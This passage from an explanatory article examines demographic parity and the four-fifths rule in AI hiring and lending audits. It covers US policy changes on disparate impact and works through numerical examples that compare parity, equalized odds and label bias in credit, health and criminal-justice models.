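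Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices (3.3%). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. A missing audit could mean that an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't qualify, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

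Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, so the published ratios are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Enforcement that depends on complaints is unlikely to work well here, because applicants often don't know that software assessed them.

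### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as low a priority as possible. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told its staff in an internal memo to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them.

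The Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9, 2026 that they were not. It did not declare the statute itself unconstitutional. Instead, it proposed a narrower reading with three corrections to the EEOC's approach:

- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related.
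- The plaintiff must show, from the first pleading onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- The plaintiff must prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

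Under this reading, a ratio of 0.75 would matter much less, because an employer could respond by giving a plausible reason for using the model. The Guidelines, by contrast, expect a formal study showing that the model predicts or measures job performance.

Other agencies acted on the opinion within weeks. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. This interim rule took effect on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis, with 60 days for public comment before OPM decided whether to keep it. In August, the Labor Department rescinded its regulations applying the Guidelines to federal contractors, effective October 26, according to the trade publication HR Daily Advisor. Agencies also abandoned disparate impact outside employment. ABC News'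 *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the Education Department dropped its rule in July, and the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC's own copy of the Guidelines matters most to private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the White House was reviewing the rescission in October. By early December, there was no report that the EEOC had issued it.

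Two related proposals would affect the measurement more directly. One would end the requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, which contain the selection rates, neither an employer nor an investigator can calculate the ratio. The other, which the EEOC published in July, would end the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Those reports don't contain selection rates.

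### What remains, and the arguments on each side

Title VII itself has not changed, so rejected applicants can still sue under it, and courts are not bound by the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of it. The Guidelines never had the force of the statute, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. If the Guidelines were withdrawn, employers would lose an accepted method for defending a test but would still need a defence. As the National Law Review notes, courts might continue to use the Guidelines' principles to judge tests, and some states and cities are adding their own bias audits and disparate-impact standards.

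The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the EEOC's approach pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so fear of a lawsuit gives employers a reason to adjust decisions by race until the gap in selection rates shrinks. New Haven did something similar when it discarded its exam. The formal studies that could justify a test are also expensive and complicated, requiring 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study. In the Office's view, disparate impact is legitimate only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination.

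Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects this account in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects members of every group. An employer can keep a test with unequal results if the test measures what the job requires and no less-discriminatory alternative exists. Her example is a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it couldn't show was related to the job, although many of them had already done such work successfully. The law gives employers a reason to check that an AI tool predicts job performance.

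Both sides accept that the law protects majority and minority groups alike. They disagree about what employers do when a ratio is low. The threshold improves hiring if employers examine the test and drop it when it doesn't work, but it produces the discrimination that Title VII forbids if they change the results by race to avoid the cost of a study. *Ricci* and the trucking case show that both can happen, though neither side gives figures on how often. The four-fifths rule also weakens the claim that nearly every practice puts employers at risk, because the agencies generally disregarded ratios above 0.8.

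The narrower reading also gives employers back much of the advantage that Congress took from them in 1991, because it presumes that ordinary tests are job-related. In 1989, the Supreme Court had left the plaintiff with the burden of persuading the court that a practice lacked a business justification, and Congress overrode that decision by placing the burden on the employer. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a stricter defence would amount to a racial quota, which the Constitution doesn't allow, but only the courts can settle whether that is right.

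European Union law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule, so a European auditor can calculate the same parity ratio but has no official threshold to compare it with. EU directives define indirect discrimination as a neutral provision or practice that puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not, on its face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

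## What equal selection rates hide about errors

A model can meet the four-fifths threshold, or even reach exact parity, while selecting the wrong people from one group. Parity can also require mistakes. If a larger share of one group would repay their loans, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve the two groups at different rates, so it could equalize the rates only by rejecting some people who would repay or approving some who wouldn't.

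### Equal rates with the wrong people selected

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of decisions that satisfy parity but are plainly unfair to individuals. In the first, an organisation wants to recruit the most talented people and treats a background in economics as a sign of talent. This works for the majority, whose most talented students go into finance. In the minority, the most talented students go into science and engineering, and the less talented go into finance. The organisation can recruit the same share of both groups and still choose the less talented members of the minority. Hiding group membership from the model would not help, because the mistake comes from treating an economics background the same way in both groups when it means opposite things.

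In the second example, a decision-maker deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their poor results seem to justify rejecting the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention a milder version in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

The same result can arise without bad intent. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender can satisfy parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, and that this may happen naturally when the lender has little or no training data on the second group. Suppose 60% of group A's 600 applicants would repay, and 40% of group B's 400, which gives 360 repayers in A and 160 in B. The lender approves half of each group and can tell exactly who would repay in A. The table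 compares two ways of choosing borrowers in B.

| | Group A, careful choice | Group B, careful choice | Group B, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 of 600 | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 300 | 160 | 80 |
| Approved, would not repay | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 17% | 50% |

The parity ratio is 1 either way. But if the lender chooses at random in B, it refuses half of the group's repayers, and 60% of the group's borrowers default, compared with none of A's. Anyone who later studies these loans will find repayment rates of 100% in A and 40% in B, a gap three times as large as the one among all applicants, whose rates were 60% and 40%.

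Dwork and colleagues' third example is subset targeting. An advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but picks people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other. Suppose it shows the advertisement to 60 members of A, of whom 1% click, and 40 members of B, of whom 50% click. Exposure satisfies parity because 10% of each group sees the advertisement, but about 97% of the people who click belong to B, so the advertiser can infer the group of someone who clicks almost with certainty.

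An advertiser can also select two groups at equal rates while excluding everyone in a subset of one group. Suppose that 10% of people with HIV have AIDS. If the advertiser refused to do business with all of those with AIDS and with 10% of people without HIV, people with and without HIV would have equal chances of refusal.

Dwork and colleagues propose treating similar people similarly, which requires an agreed measure of how similar any two people are for the task. They admit that such a measure is hard to obtain. They also show that similar treatment can still allow discrimination. In their example, a minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people. A bank advertises worse loan terms to people with low credit scores, who include 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority. People with similar scores see the same terms. But a bank that wanted to avoid the minority could replace the worse offer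 with a hostile message, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. Parity would prevent this because the bank would have to show the message to equal shares of both groups. Dwork and colleagues therefore designed a method that enforces parity while treating similar people within each group alike.

### Why a perfect predictor fails

Hardt and colleagues also object that parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A perfect predictor approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, so its selection rates equal the base rates. In the example, it approves 360 of 600 applicants from A (60%) and 160 of 400 from B (40%), which gives a parity ratio of 0.67.

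This is lower than the 0.75 ratio of the lender's current model, which approves 300 people from A and 150 from B. Since both groups have more repayers than approvals, the current model refuses at least 60 repayers in A and 10 in B. An auditor who compared only the parity ratios would prefer the current model to one that makes no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it reproduces what actually happens. The recorded base rates may be wrong, but parity and perfect accuracy conflict under any set of labels whose base rates differ between the groups.

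To reach parity, a lender with perfect information must make mistakes on purpose. If it approves 50% of each group, it turns away at least 60 repayers in A and approves at least 40 non-repayers in B. It can choose a different common rate, which changes who bears the errors:

| Common selection rate | Repayers refused in A | Non-repayers approved in B | Total errors | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
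| 40% | 120 | 0 | 120 | 77% |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 42% |
| 60% | 0 | 80 | 80 | 8% |

The last column assumes, as in the textbook example of lending, that a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. Approving 60% of each group causes the fewest errors but eliminates nearly all the profit, because every error is a bad loan. A lender required to satisfy parity would therefore approve 40% of each group. Group B's approvals would be the same as under a perfect predictor, and the only change would be the refusal of 120 people in A who would have repaid. Requiring equal rates therefore doesn't guarantee any additional loans for the disadvantaged group.

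### The minimum number of errors

In the table, the two groups' error rates always add up to 20 percentage points, which is the difference between the base rates. At a common selection rate of 50%, for instance, the lender makes 60 errors among 600 people in A and 40 among 400 in B, and 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, showed that no model that satisfies parity can do better. The two error rates must sum to at least the gap in base rates. The proof takes three steps:

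1. In any group of n people, the number selected is TP + FP, and the number with a positive label is TP + FN. The selection rate minus the base rate is therefore (FP − FN)/n.
2. The group's error rate is (FP + FN)/n, which can't be smaller than the size of that difference. If q is the selection rate and p the base rate, the error rate is at least |q − p|.
3. Under parity, both groups have the same q. The error rates therefore sum to at least |q − p_A| + |q − p_B|. Since q is a single point on the line between 0 and 1, its distances to p_A and p_B can't add up to less than the distance between them, |p_A − p_B|.

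At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the gap between the base rates, here 10%. The sum of the two error rates is smallest only if the selection rate q lies between the two base rates and each group has just one kind of error. If the lender approved 30% of each group, it would refuse at least 180 repayers in A and 40 in B, and the error rates would sum to at least 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

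Allowing some difference in selection rates lowers the minimum sum of the error rates by the same amount. A lender that approved 60% of A and 48% of B would just meet the four-fifths threshold. The selection rates would differ by 12 points, so the error rates would have to sum to at least 20 − 12 = 8 points. Those 8 points correspond to the 32 non-repayers whom the lender must approve in B.

The second step is also useful for an audit without labels. If an auditor knows the base rates from another source, they can compare them with the selection rates to find a minimum error rate for each group, but not a maximum. The lender that chose at random in B had an error rate of 50% there (80 repayers refused and 120 non-repayers approved), but an auditor with just the selection rate and base rate could have concluded only that it was at least 10%.

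### The conflict with equalized odds

Even an imperfect model can't satisfy parity and equalized odds together when base rates differ, unless it is useless. In any group, adding up the selected people with positive and with negative labels gives

selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Equalized odds makes both of these the same in every group. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's then gives

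q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

Parity makes the left-hand side zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model approves people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate. The share of approved people who repay is then the group's base rate, so an approval gives no information about whether a person will repay.

The equation also gives the size of the conflict. With base rates of 60% and 40%, a model that satisfies equalized odds has a wider gap in selection rates the better it predicts:

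| True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 10% | 58% | 42% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |

The mediocre model in the second row meets the four-fifths threshold, but the much better model in the third row doesn't. If the base rates were 45% and 40%, however, the better model would select 46% and 42%, for a ratio of 0.91. No useful model can satisfy both criteria exactly when base rates differ, but a good model can come close when the difference is small.

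Bargh and colleagues published a similar derivation in January 2026. The incompatibility was already known, but they add a way to draw it. If a group has base rate p and the model selects a share q of it, the possible combinations of error rates form a straight line:

TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q/p.

With q = 0.5, the lines are TPR = 0.83 − 0.67 × FPR for group A and TPR = 1.25 − 1.5 × FPR for group B. A model that satisfies both criteria must be at a point on both lines. They cross only where TPR and FPR are both 0.5, which is random selection. For any other pair of points, one on each line, the groups differ in true positive rate, false positive rate, or both.

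In their invented mortgage example, a third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young workers repaid on time. Unlike random preselection, the models below predict better than chance, but each equalises only two of the three rates.

| Model | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Share of those preselected who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Experienced | 70% | 30% | 43% | 54% |
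| | Young | 70% | 30% | 34% | 21% |
| Parity and equal true positive rates | Experienced | 70% | 10% | 30% | 78% |
| | Young | 70% | 26% | 30% | 23% |
| Parity and equal false positive rates | Experienced | 45% | 30% | 35% | 43% |
| | Young | 80% | 30% | 35% | 23% |

The first model satisfies equalized odds, but its parity ratio is 0.78. The second satisfies parity and equal opportunity, so a model can meet both criteria even when base rates differ. But under the second model, young workers who won't repay are over twice as likely to pass as experienced workers who won't. Under the third, experienced workers who would repay are little more than half as likely to pass as young workers who would.

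Combining parity with equal opportunity can also require more errors. When the lender approved half of each group as accurately as possible, it accepted 83% of A's repayers and all of B's. To equalise these rates while still approving half of each group, it could replace about 27 of the repayers it approved in B with non-repayers. This would raise the errors in B from 40 to about 94 without helping anyone in A.

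The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has an assessment framework for cases in which an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. The framework compares each group's share of those selected with its share of the population, which is equivalent to testing for parity. Researchers have used the same comparison to study checks on recipients of Dutch student grants. This comparison can show parity even when one group suffers far more false accusations, or show a disparity even when error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, therefore recommend examining whether base rates differ before relying on parity. They add that parity is not relevant where a decision requires only equal error rates, as a judicial one might.

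### How much accuracy parity costs in practice

The minimum error assumes perfect information, so it doesn't predict what an actual lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues estimated this for US credit scores, using 301,536 scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They counted someone as a defaulter if the person fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender made money on groups of borrowers in which more than 82% did not default, so a bad loan cost it about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good borrower. They then calculated the most profitable cut-offs under different rules:

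| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs chosen only for profit | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Parity cost about 30% of the profit, over four times as much as equal opportunity. Among people who would not default, Black people found it much harder to qualify than others with a single cut-off, but easier with parity. The percentages depend heavily on the assumed costs and on the definition of default. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because it better illustrates the differences between the criteria. At the common cut-off score of 620, the rate of such defaults is 18%, compared with about 2% for an individual new loan.

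In a recent case study, nearly equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy far more for Black people than for everyone else. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used data from COMPAS, the software US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They trained a series of models with different gaps in selection rates, and compared the most accurate with one whose gap was close to zero. They measured accuracy as agreement with COMPAS's own division of people into high and low risk, because the main dataset doesn't record who reoffended. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black people and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. When they repeated the comparison for Hispanic people, it fell from 77.4% to 60.3%.

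A second dataset does contain reoffending within two years. The counts that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report for 1,244 people show how the model achieved parity:

| | Black people, most accurate model | Black people, parity model | Others, most accurate model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 403 of 621 (65%) | 607 of 621 (98%) | 541 of 623 (87%) | 614 of 623 (99%) |
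| Reoffended, rated high risk | 155 of 262 (59%) | 12 of 262 (5%) | 55 of 179 (31%) | 8 of 179 (4%) |
| Did not reoffend, rated high risk | 63 of 359 (18%) | 2 of 359 (1%) | 27 of 444 (6%) | 1 of 444 (0.2%) |
| Correct predictions | 73% | 59% | 76% | 72% |

The parity ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.99 because the model rated nearly everyone as low risk. Rating everyone as low risk would have been right for 58% of Black people and 71% of the others, and the parity model was only one or two points more accurate than that. It also came close to equalized odds. When base rates differ, the equation allows equalized odds and parity together only if people who reoffend and people who don't are rated low risk at the same rate. The model rated about 99% of those who did not reoffend and 95% of those who did as low risk, in both groups. But it wrongly rated only 3 people as high risk, compared with 90 for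 the most accurate model. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary detention against missed reoffending, which can't be decided from accuracy alone.

The same study seems to show that equalized odds lowers agreement with COMPAS's ratings much less than demographic parity does. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used equalized odds as the constraint, agreement fell only from 73.8% to 69.2% for Black people and rose from 80.4% to 81.7% for the others. But the resulting model was still far from equalized odds on actual reoffending. Among people who reoffended, it had rated 51% of Black people and 72% of the others as low risk. The study therefore compares a model that almost reached demographic parity with one that only partly met equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect, since each of their rules satisfies its criterion.

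Accuracy also fell unevenly in an earlier study of US mortgage applications from 2019 by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise. Adjusting a model for parity reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, but by almost 15 for Black applicants and almost 2 for the rest. The adjusted model approved 12,494 Black applicants, up from 4,722, and 157,679 others, up from 148,611. The study used lenders' past decisions as labels, not repayment, so approving someone whom a lender had refused counted as an error even if that person would have repaid. The 15-point fall therefore doesn't measure losses on loans.

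Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that their own results, too, overstate how much parity reduces accuracy, because rearrests are a biased measure of reoffending. They also cite research on model multiplicity, the finding that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well, so a developer may be able to choose one with more equal selection rates without losing accuracy. Their experiment doesn't demonstrate this, since the models with smaller gaps were generally less accurate.

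Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the gap between their base rates. In the reoffending data, the recorded base rates differ by 13 points, while the most accurate model's error rates are 27% and 24%, which sum to 52 points before rounding. In principle, another model could therefore satisfy parity without exceeding that sum. But if a model is accurate enough that its error rates sum to less than the gap, reaching parity must increase them in total.

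## When the labels themselves are biased

Most objections to demographic parity depend on the labels being correct. They are much weaker if there is label bias, meaning that labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. Labels may record past discrimination, as when a biased manager's old ratings of CVs become the training data for hiring software. They may also measure a poor stand-in for the quality that matters. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all compare predictions with labels, so either fault can distort them. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, and *Machine learning fairness notions* therefore describes it as suitable when flawed or biased measurement has made the label untrustworthy.

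Suppose that half of each group would repay the lender, give or take a few weeks: 300 of group A's 600 applicants and 200 of group B's 400. In the past, the lender's staff overlooked short delays by borrowers from A but recorded the same delays by borrowers from B as defaults. The records therefore show only 150 repayers in B. A model that predicts these records perfectly gives the following results:

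| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 37.5% |
| True positive rate, from the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, from the records | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, from actual repayment | 100% | 75% |

The model passes every label-based check, although it refuses a quarter of B's repayers. The parity ratio of 0.75 is the only sign that something may be wrong. Raising B's selection rate to 50% would fix only the number of approvals. The records give the same label to the 50 people who paid a little late and the 200 who never paid, so the lender might approve some of the 200 instead of the 50.

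### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of label bias comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that gives patients risk scores, which health systems use to find those who need extra help with complex conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for this help, and those from the 55th to the 96th may qualify if their doctor agrees. The software did not use race as an input.

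The researchers compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how sick the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

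The software predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem. An auditor who checked the predictions against the recorded costs would therefore have found nothing wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers used a different label, the number of chronic illnesses.

NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes how the researchers then simulated a fairer programme by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

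These figures also show that a parity check would have failed here. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so their selection rate was already higher than that of white patients. If the programme takes the top 3% of patients, the rates are approximately:

| | Black patients | White patients | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4.3% | 2.8% | 0.65 |
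| After the simulated correction | 11.4% | 1.8% | 0.16 |

An auditor aiming for parity would have moved places in the programme from Black to white patients, making the bias worse. Black patients were sicker on average, so a programme for the sickest people should have selected them at a much higher rate than white patients. The case is strong evidence against trusting a convenient label, but it doesn't support equal selection rates as a fix.

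It concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also notes this limitation. The remedy, choosing a better label, applies more widely. The later study compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and found that 1,024 records, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased one.

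### Two assumptions about the data

Whether parity is appropriate depends on why the recorded outcomes differ. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities on which a decision should depend, such as a student's ability, from the data that stand in for them, such as test scores. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so anyone who wants to judge a decision process must assume something about it. The paper formalizes two common assumptions:

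- "What you see is what you get": the data show people nearly as they are. The distance between any two people in the data differs from their true distance by at most a small amount, ε.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true qualities, so any large gap in the data comes from distortion.

Under the first assumption, decision-makers should treat people alike if their data are alike, as Dwork and colleagues proposed. Criteria that use labels, such as equalized odds, also make sense because the labels are accurate. Enforcing parity would be unfair to individuals, since equally able people from different groups could get different decisions.

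The second assumption supports parity. Friedler and colleagues call a process discriminatory if it changes the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. If the groups start within ε of each other and parity keeps their decisions within ε′, the process can't have moved them far apart, so the ratio of between-group to within-group change is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ, where δ is a small random shift that keeps the denominator above zero. This guarantee holds no matter how badly the data distort the true qualities.

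Distorted data alone don't justify parity, though. Suppose two groups differ in ability, and biased tests exaggerate the difference. Selecting people by their test scores would carry the exaggeration into the decisions, but equal selection rates would ignore the real difference, so some members of the abler group would be rejected while less able members of the other group were selected.

In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) state the two assumptions in terms of the true outcome Y′ and the recorded outcome Y. The first is that Y′ = Y, and the second is that Y′ is independent of group membership. They contradict each other if recorded outcomes differ between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out.

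In the lender's data, 50% of A and 37.5% of B are recorded as having repaid. Either the groups' repayment rates differ by 12.5 points, or staff mislabelled a quarter of B's repayers. The records would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which explanation is true. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, arrest records will show a gap even if both groups reoffend equally often. To find out whether the groups really differ, a researcher would need evidence that doesn't depend on arrests, just as the health study needed diagnoses as well as costs.

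### Wrong records and real disadvantages

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but decision-makers should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances such as poor schools. The mathematics is the same for both readings. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that this merges two problems that need separate treatment. These are measurement bias, which makes the data misrepresent people's abilities, and "life's bias", which affects the abilities themselves through unequal schools, income or connections.

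In a lending example from Reuben Binns, women have a worse record of repayment than men. One possible reason is that lenders gave men more time to pay, in which case the labels are wrong and approving more women can mean approving people who would repay. Another is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. The labels would then be right, and equal approval rates would bring more defaults among women or more refusals of men who would repay. Parity would no longer correct an error, though there may still be a moral case for it, since people aren't responsible for the circumstances they were born into.

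Not every such difference is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality people aren't responsible for, including inequality that comes from natural talent. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from talent if they also benefit the worst-off. Hertweck and colleagues reject the natural rule that parity should be required if and only if groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust disadvantage has created a gap. They use two invented cases to argue that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for requiring parity.

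In one example, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies more often have a severe disorder. Treatment before birth cures it but causes recurrent migraines. A perfect test would select that group for treatment more often. Equalizing the rates would mean leaving some sick babies untreated or treating some healthy ones, which helps nobody. The gap is unjust, but parity is the wrong response to it. The health programme is similar because the sicker group needs more help, whatever the cause.

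The other case concerns rescue drones after a flood. Sending them to the crowded city saves the most lives, but it makes a group that mostly lives there ten times as likely to be rescued as another group in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances even if no injustice led people to live where they do, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. They admit this example is less conclusive than the first.

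### Learning from biased labels

If labels are biased, a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens. In their model, group B is a share r of the population. The best possible classifier selects the same share p of each group and is wrong about each person with probability η. The groups therefore have equal base rates, so the model assumes that "we're all equal".

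Only the training data for group B is biased. Each positive case may be missing, or its label may be flipped to negative with probability ν. Both happen at random, regardless of the person's features. The learner has unlimited training data and chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on it while meeting a fairness constraint, which the learner checks on the same biased data.

Suppose the best classifier can tell exactly who would repay (η = 0), but the labels of 60% of B's 200 repayers have flipped, so only 80 still appear as repayers.

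| Rule | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Approve A's repayers and nobody in B | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Approve nobody | 300 | 80 | 380 |

Without a constraint, the learner refuses everyone in B. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the learner could then approve nobody in A either, at a cost of 300 errors. It therefore chooses the best classifier. That classifier satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased data, since random flips remove the same proportion of the repayers it selects and of those it misses. Blum and Stangl prove that, when flips are the only bias, the constraint recovers the best classifier if

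(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

For recovery to work, group A must be large enough and the labels predictable enough to outweigh the errors in B. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, recovery works for any amount of either bias or both, as long as some positive labels remain.

Equalized odds is unreliable when some labels are wrong. In the example, 120 of the 320 people in B with negative labels are repayers who were mislabelled, so the best classifier appears to have a false positive rate of 37.5% in B and zero in A.

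Demographic parity fails when positive cases are missing. If half of B's 200 repayers are absent from the training data, the best classifier selects 100 of the remaining 300 people in B, or a third, but half of A. To reach parity with the fewest errors, the learner also approves 50 non-repayers in B. Among B's real applicants, this model would approve 250 of 400, or 62.5%, so it overcorrects. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both recover the best classifier in this case.

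Blum and Stangl conclude that parity is inadequate for flipped labels too, but they give no calculation for that case, and their model doesn't support the conclusion. Flipping a label doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still selects half of each group. The first and third rows of the table both satisfy parity, and the first has far fewer errors. In the general case, the condition for parity is the same as for equal opportunity. With missing cases, parity fails because the learner checks selection rates on the distorted training data. A lender could avoid this by checking them on a representative sample of applicants, which doesn't require labels.

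Parity depends on the assumption that base rates are equal, and equal opportunity depends on the assumption that the label bias is random. In the late-payment example, the mislabelled borrowers had something in common that the model could learn, and the model refused all of them while still meeting equal opportunity on the recorded labels.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models. An equal opportunity constraint still recovers the most accurate classifier under simple conditions on the bias, provided that classifier is fair and robust. The proof doesn't cover cases where the most accurate classifier violates the constraint.

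In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan criticize researchers who design a model to correct label bias and then measure its accuracy against the same biased labels. In the table above, that practice would rank the model that refuses all of B first, with 80 errors against 120. Wick and colleagues varied the amount and type of bias in controlled tests and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared once the evaluation took the bias into account.

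### How much bias parity corrects

In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examined the objections of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt and colleagues, and found the case against parity "rather weak". Räz argues that parity has a distinctive role among fairness criteria. The examples from Dwork and colleagues show that parity is not sufficient for fairness, but it could still be one of several requirements. Some of these examples also depend on where the auditor measures parity. Friedler and colleagues point out that if an employer reaches parity only in interviews, the discrimination shows up in the final hiring decisions.

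The objection that parity rules out a perfect predictor is also weaker when labels are biased. A model that perfectly predicts biased labels reproduces their bias, and measuring parity can still reveal the gap in selection rates.

However, equal rates correct label bias only if the bias accounts for the whole gap. Suppose group A's labels are accurate, but an unknown share ν of group B's repayers are recorded as defaulters, and the lender approves half of each group. If B has 150 recorded repayers, the actual number is 150/(1 − ν).

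| Share of B's repayers mislabelled | Actual repayers in B | Approvals in B under parity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 200 | 50 too many |
| 10% | 167 | 200 | 33 too many |
| 25% | 200 | 200 | None |
| 40% | 250 | 200 | 50 too few |

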